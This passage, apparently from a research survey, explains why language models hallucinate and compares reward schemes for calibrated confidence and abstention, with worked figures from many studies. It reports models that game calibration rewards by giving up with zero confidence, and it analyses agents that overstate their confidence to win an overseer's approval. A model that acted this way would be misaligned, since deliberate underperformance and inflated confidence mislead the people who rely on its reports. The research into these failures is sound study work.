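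$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the share of test items it misclassifies. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the source gives them.

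The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the misclassification rate and at least twice that to the model's error rate. Below the threshold, the misclassified items are valid texts. If the source assigns them a total probability of $P$, they add $P/2$ to the misclassification rate. The model assigns at least $P - \delta$ to texts below the threshold. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this goes to valid texts, because the model assigns each one at most $1/|E|$, and the rest goes to errors. Adding the two sides gives the bound.

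Suppose the source mentions 100 people's birthdays equally often, and the model has seen 80 of them. It states those 80 correctly and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 20 people. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 false ones. The classifier rejects the 20 unseen birthdays, which make up 10% of the test, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound implies that at least 19.7% of the model's statements are wrong, and the actual figure is 19.9%.

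Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample, such as the facts a training set lacks. The share of items that occur exactly once in the sample estimates the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These needn't be the birthdays it saw once, which only indicate how many it never saw.

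The formal version of this result subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training set grows. If 20% of the examples appear only once and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed error rate is at least about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The result also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that each can be written in only one way.

Calibration, meaning a small $\delta$, is the most important assumption. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ because the training text contains few such replies. Pretraining favours both a small $\delta$ and calibrated answers, because otherwise a simple rescaling of probabilities would lower the loss. The bound already allows for honest abstentions in the training text, so adding them doesn't remove it. Calibration here concerns how often statements occur in text, so a model that declines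 to answer can still be well calibrated in the confidence it states.

Some hallucinations have causes other than unseen facts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, adds the example of references to books and articles. Publications are usually mentioned many times, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

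*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for every computable model. The proof lists all models and all inputs, then defines the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second on the second, and so on. It counts any output other than the true one as a hallucination, including "I don't know", so the theorem shows that no model can be right about everything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' work, holds that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. A database that answers a fixed list of questions and declines all others never hallucinates, but it is not very useful. The practical question is how many right answers a model must give up to avoid wrong ones.

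### Why ordinary grading favours a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, while the expected score of "I don't know" is 0. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, a model that guesses a random date when asked for someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

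A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper printed 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The journal version has the right figure.) An answer with a 90% chance of being right is worth 0.6 points on average, one with a 75% chance is worth nothing, and one with a 60% chance costs 0.6. The random birthday now costs 2.99.

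Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for abstaining. To see how this scoring affects attempts to reduce hallucination, they tested a simple remedy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The share of wrong answers in the table was calculated from the published scores.

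| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 7, 14 |

The check removed between a third and slightly more than two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who judged it only by accuracy would reject it for all four models.

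Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can abstain when a wrong answer would lose points and guess otherwise. With a stated penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust enough at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, where all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering.

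### From benchmarks to rewards

Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and which model to release, so the scores influence training indirectly, without updating the model's weights. How far the argument applies to a reward depends on how that reward scores abstentions.

It applies exactly to the usual verifiable reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reference model faces many obscure questions that it can't tell apart. It guesses on 20% of them and abstains on the rest, and 10% of its guesses are right. The odds of guessing under the KL-penalised optimum are then $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times those of the reference model.

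| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 4% | 36% | 60% |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 6% | 58% | 35% |
| Optimum, β = 0.02 | 10% | 88% | 3% |

Accuracy and the number of false statements both rise about fivefold. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This reward gives the last two the same score, which is the kind of information loss the Proxy Compression Hypothesis describes. Developers could fix this by scoring the two outcomes differently, and the reward would still be a single number.

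A reward learned from preferences can score "I don't know" above a wrong answer, because raters can prefer it. Suppose raters notice a share $m$ of errors. They prefer "I don't know" to an answer they notice is wrong, and prefer any other answer to "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then wins $1 - m(1-p)$ of its comparisons with "I don't know".

| Share of errors that raters notice | A guess wins most comparisons if its chance of being right is above |
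|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 50% or less | 0% |

Careful raters would discourage wild guesses, but raters who miss half the errors would favour any guess over "I don't know", much as a test that marks answers only right or wrong does. Raters may also notice a smaller share of errors as training goes on. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people with only a few minutes per question accepted more wrong answers from models after RLHF than before. The instructions raters receive matter too. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness first in the final evaluation.

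There is little direct evidence on how reward models score a plain "I don't know". *One Bias After Another* provides the closest evidence, finding that reward models score direct wrong answers above hedged ones. WildBench, the one benchmark in Kalai and colleagues' review without right-or-wrong grading, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues infer from its rubric that an abstention may score lower than a "fair" answer containing hallucinations, but they didn't measure the scores. Mohsin and colleagues say that binary grading on benchmarks causes reward hacking and overconfidence in RLHF, but a preference reward isn't binary, and the comparisons it is trained on could teach it to favour abstention.

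### Hallucination before and after reward training

The InstructGPT paper reports that on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information in the prompt, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. But the version with supervised fine-tuning alone made up less than the version that also had RLHF, so the improvement over GPT-3 came before RLHF, which reversed part of it. Raters still preferred the RLHF model's answers overall, as one would expect if they gave other qualities more weight or missed some of the inventions. However, these tasks test whether a model stays within a given text, not whether it admits to not knowing something.

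Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF, DPO and training on AI feedback reduce some hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Base models can copy these errors from their training text, and raters can often recognise them. A wrong birthday for an obscure person is harder to catch, because the rater would have to look up the date and the reward model may never have seen it.

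In its April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported higher hallucination rates for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones. It expected smaller models such as o4-mini to know less. A correctness reward that gives no credit for abstaining could produce this pattern, but OpenAI published no training run with a different reward, and o1 had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

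OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses one and an abstention earns zero, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4. A developer can therefore remove most of a model's false answers while losing little accuracy, although GPT-5-mini would still have scored higher, at 0, by abstaining on every question.

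### Rates in current models

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. At launch, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

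The company's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully right, which also include partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 90% therefore means that when a model doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 90% of the time, not that 90% of all its answers are wrong.

Rates have moved in both directions in 2026. OpenAI's fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded, 67.2%, but its extra right and wrong answers cancelled out in the net score.

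Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the benchmark, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. The lowest hallucination rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. A model could reach 0% by never answering, so these rates mean little without accuracy. The table compares Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score, with Fable, which is the most accurate. Artificial Analysis published the net scores, Carbon's hallucination rate and Fable's accuracy. The other figures are estimates calculated from these.

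| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |

Which model ranks higher depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the user will check every answer, and Carbon is better otherwise. Models with broadly similar abilities differ widely in how often they guess, which shows that current training methods don't make frequent guessing unavoidable. The cause is unclear because developers rarely publish how they reward or penalize abstention.

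OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often Astra makes errors in ordinary use.

### Doubt that doesn't stop an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that something inside a model does distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, so its guessing needs another explanation. They studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Each set also included answerable questions.

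Nguyen and colleagues measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining before it wrote its first word. At that point, a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. They took the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

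The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore had some information about which questions lacked an answer, but they often answered them anyway. The margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

To find where the decision comes from, Nguyen and colleagues used the fact that the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from a model's components (its attention heads and feed-forward layers). They gave each component an adjustable gate that could reduce its output, without changing the model's weights. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open every gate or to close every gate. The components whose gates resisted this pressure, a median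 of 5.2% of all components, formed the "commit-abstain circuit".

Nguyen and colleagues report that components that promote answering act in earlier layers, while components that promote abstention act later and are too weak to override them. Moderately scaling up the abstention components' output cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

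The two labels do not fully match what the components do. Removing the components said to promote answering made the models answer more often, with 31.7% of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and 3.4% flipping the other way. The gating method also selects the "abstention" components because closing their gates helps separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Those components may push towards abstention in general without responding to real doubt, which would explain why amplifying them caused so many needless abstentions.

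Nguyen and colleagues got a stronger practical result by training a small network to decide, using only the circuit's contributions, whether the model should answer. The network was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% when the decision was based on the model's own margin. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit was right about 69% of the time, so the training labels alone don't account for the gain. The improvement averaged 6.9 percentage points on two unfamiliar datasets, with two larger models added.

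Most of that gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the test questions were unanswerable, as the reported averages imply, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25%.

The study shows that models have some usable information about their own uncertainty, so a lack of such information can't be the only reason they guess. It doesn't show that reward training stopped them from using it. All ten models had already gone through instruction tuning, and the study didn't compare them with their base versions. It also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when somebody's birthday is. Measuring the same margin in one model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after reward training would show which stage pushes the model towards answering. Changing the reward for abstention during reward training would test the grading argument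 directly.

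## Rewards that make honest confidence pay

Developers can train a model to state its confidence honestly by asking for a numerical confidence rating with every answer and scoring both. But the most obvious way to score confidence teaches models to give wrong answers on purpose.

### Proper scoring rules and their loophole

A scoring rule gives points for a stated confidence $c$ once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating one's true chance of being right earns the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement earns less. The Brier score is strictly proper. As a reward it is $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

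$$-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2 \;=\; -(c-p)^2 \;-\; p(1-p).$$

The first term is highest when $c = p$, so for any given answer the model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. But the model also chooses the answer, and the second term depends on that choice. An attempt with a 60% chance of success and an honestly stated confidence scores −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0, the highest score possible.

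In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) closed this loophole by adding 1 point for a right answer, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model reports 60% confidence, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. Claiming 100% confidence would lower the average to 0.20, and a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence still earns 0. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average when the model reports $p$ as its confidence, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more on average.

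Both the size of the correctness reward and the scoring rule matter. The table shows the expected reward for honest confidence under four schemes. The logarithmic score gives $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. A model that gives up, by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
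|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Giving up earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below 50% with the doubled Brier term, or below about 65% with the log score.

### When a scheme can't be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which schemes are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They set three conditions:

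- Interpretability: $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls.
- Proper scoring: honest confidence maximises the expected reward.
- Best effort: the expected reward for honest confidence rises with the chance of being right.

The first condition follows from the other two. The third can be tested using the slope of the expected reward for honesty, $pf(p)+(1-p)g(p)$. This slope is $f(p)-g(p)$, because the terms that come from changing the stated confidence cancel at the honest optimum. Effort therefore raises the expected reward only if a right answer earns more than a wrong one given with the same confidence. The doubled Brier scheme fails this test because, at a confidence of 0, it gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log score fails however large the correctness reward is, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0.

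Safe schemes are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Imagine a test at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1. A model that states a confidence of $c$ answers the tests with thresholds below $c$ and abstains on the others. If test $t$ has weight $w(t)$, its total points are

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

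Setting $w(t)=2(1-t)$ gives $f(c)=1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c)=-c^2$, the rewards used in RLCR. Tan and colleagues prove that any scheme meeting slightly weaker versions of their conditions can be written this way for some $w$, apart from constants added to $f$ and $g$.

The choice of weights determines which mistakes are expensive. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right but states something else.

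| Scheme | Cost of stating 40% | Cost of stating 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| More weight on low thresholds than RLCR ("Overconfidence-4") | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Equal weight on all thresholds ("Brier-log hybrid") | 0.038 | 0.077 |

Honesty is optimal under the schemes in the last three rows, so the differences between them matter only when training falls short of the optimum, as it usually does. In experiments with three models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, confidence generally fell as the scheme put more weight on high thresholds. A developer of a medical assistant might reasonably prefer a scheme that errs towards underconfidence.

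### Models that gave up on purpose

Tan and colleagues also trained models on unsafe schemes to see whether the models would exploit them. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training on two sets of questions. DeepMath-103K contains maths problems. HotpotQA-Modified contains questions about supplied passages, but the researchers removed two passages at random, which makes a question harder if it needs one of them.

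| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy, medium, hard | DeepMath: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% | 53.1%, 39.4%, 41.9% |
| Brier alone | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2%, 6.2%, 2.0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| RLCR | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% | 51.1%, 38.0%, 39.8% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1%, 40.0%, 19.2% | 33.1%, 22.6%, 29.2% |

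By the end of training, models trained with the unsafe schemes sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified fell by 16% on the easy questions and 54% on the hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. The models hacked a reward meant to produce honesty, even though its checks on correctness and confidence both worked as designed.

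Training doesn't always find a loophole in the reward. On another set of maths problems, the doubled Brier term did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model solved less than a third of the time. Damani and colleagues likewise found that the log score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only a few points. But they also used the log score to train a model to predict the next draw from five options, and allowed the invalid answer "−1". The model learned to answer "−1" with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

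A safe scheme can still give poor results. The Brier-log hybrid meets all three conditions, but training with it gave 13 to 20 points lower accuracy on DeepMath than training with the correctness reward. The conditions describe the best policy under the reward, which training may not reach.

### What RLCR achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then its confidence in the answer. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, which covered trivia, science, maths and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second 7B model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

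| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, then separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere. The correctness reward scored 0.50, which is chance, in both cases. RLCR therefore did more than lower confidence overall, which was most of what PPO-M and PPO-C achieved.

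The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 and used fewer than half as many tokens as with it.

The improvement in calibration only partly transfers to new subjects. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and on unfamiliar questions the model's confidences in contradictory answers often summed to more than 100%. After training on maths, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.49 for the correctness reward, but its accuracy was slightly lower (50.9% against 52.5%). The gain also varies by model. On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

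One obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already does, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model states 95% confidence nearly every time, it rarely states 40% during training, so there are few chances to reward that answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler method rewards abstention instead of asking the model for a numerical confidence. A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $a$ for "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p-1$, so answering is better than abstaining only when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$. *TIAR* (2026) notes that with $a = 0$ this threshold is 50% for every question.

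In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied $a$ for two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the option to abstain | – | 44.8%, 48.6%, 6.6% | 65.4%, 27.3%, 7.3% |
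| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 55.7%, 27.0%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48.0%, 10.3%, 41% |

For Qwen, only the highest setting clearly reduced errors compared with the untrained model, and it lost about one right answer for every wrong answer it avoided. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

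Granite's accuracy helps explain its jump to near-total abstention. Without the option to abstain, it got 46.8% of the questions right, for an average reward of −0.06. A model that couldn't tell which questions it knew should therefore abstain on everything once the reward for abstaining, $a$, rises above −0.06. The jump came between $a = -0.25$ and $a = 0$, a range that includes this threshold. Granite could tell to some extent which questions it knew, since at $a = 0$ it got 71% of the questions it attempted right.

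Incentives don't explain every such jump. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that models answered nearly everything at $a = -1$ and far less at $a = -0.9$, where answering still has the higher expected reward if the chance of being correct is above 5%. Raising $a$ further changed little. GRPO probably contributes to this, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If half the sampled responses to a question are wrong and half are abstentions, the push towards abstaining is equally strong whether abstention earns −0.9 or 0. *KARL* (2026) found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining. Abstention can then spread until every sample in a group is "I don't know", which makes all the group's rewards equal, so learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill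 Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the same kind of collapse in theory.

Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended maths and never learned to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. When it was first fine-tuned on examples with 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of problems. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, right answers fell from 66% to 35%, while wrong answers fell only from 34% to 26%.

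Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) got a much better trade-off in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their reward is 1 if a second model finds no contradiction between the answer and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 otherwise, so a right answer and "I don't know" both get a reward of 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Some of the shares are calculated from the reported rates.

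| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| "I don't know" | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

On PopQA, the model left more than half the questions unanswered, most of which it would have got wrong. It gave up about 2 right answers and avoided 44 wrong ones per 100 questions. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost knowledge.

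The same all-or-nothing reward works on longer text. In biographies, it cut the average number of factual claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). Rewarding the model for the share of its claims that the documents supported led it to write vague or trivially true statements, and its win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the all-or-nothing reward, the win rate fell only to 53.9%.

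Abstaining earns this model the same reward as a correct answer, so only the KL penalty keeps it answering. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model produced short, uninformative replies.

Training with an abstention reward also locks in how cautious the model is. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that each penalty for wrong answers produces only one balance between accuracy and the number of questions answered. If the model instead reports calibrated confidence, a doctor can ignore answers below 95% and a quiz player can use the same model and accept anything above 30%.

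### When confidence buys something else

Honest confidence is optimal under a proper score only if the stated number affects nothing else the model gains from. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that states its confidence before acting. An overseer approves the action if the confidence is high enough, and the agent earns extra reward for approved actions.

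If an agent has a 60% chance of success but needs to state 80% to get approval, a Brier term of weight 1 lowers its expected reward by $(0.8-0.6)^2 = 0.04$ compared with stating 60%. If approval adds more than that, the agent earns more by overstating. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent in this setting can always choose the most useful action, state its true chance of success and get approval. The proof assumes that on some tasks the best action's chance of success is below the approval threshold, and that the agent knows this chance while the overseer doesn't.

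It also uses a stricter definition of calibration than ECE. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 70% chance on the rest. If it states 80% every time, its ECE is zero and it clears the threshold on every task, but the overseer can no longer tell from its statements which tasks are risky. The Brier score penalises this by only 0.01 per task, so a modest reward for approval outweighs the penalty.

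The overseer can manage this conflict by requiring a higher stated confidence than the chance of success it wants. Suppose approval adds 0.04 to the agent's reward and the overseer wants to approve tasks with at least a 60% chance of success. It can then require a stated confidence of 80%. Agents with a true chance between 60% and 80% will overstate to reach the threshold, but those below 60% won't, because the penalty for overstating would exceed the reward for approval. The overseer then approves the right tasks, although many of the stated numbers are false. In this example, the method fails once approval adds more than 0.16. Another remedy is to have a separate model report the confidence, with no reward for approval, but that model must estimate the agent's chances as accurately as the agent does.

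The theorem doesn't apply to RLCR's own reward, because the point for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated confidence. It would apply if a developer added a Brier term to an ordinary preference reward, because the reward model's bias towards confident wording would have the same role as the overseer's approval. Giving the Brier term more weight would reduce the overstatement, but wouldn't eliminate it if the preference for confidence is smooth.

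### The need for a check on correctness

RLCR and the abstention rewards need a way to tell whether an answer is right, which ordinary RLHF often lacks. Damani and colleagues matched answers against known ones, and Chen and colleagues used retrieved documents. Neither check would work for advice on how to handle a difficult conversation, where there may be no right answer. Tan and colleagues assume that every answer is either completely right or completely wrong, and leave partial credit to future work.

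A proper scoring rule can also reward overconfidence when the checker is faulty. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts all of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones. Its answers then pass 70% of the time, so the scoring rule rewards it for stating 70%. The model would be overconfident about whether its answers are true, even though it is well calibrated about whether they will be accepted. If the checkers are people with a few minutes per question, and training makes wrong answers more persuasive, the pass rate rises further above the share of answers that are right.
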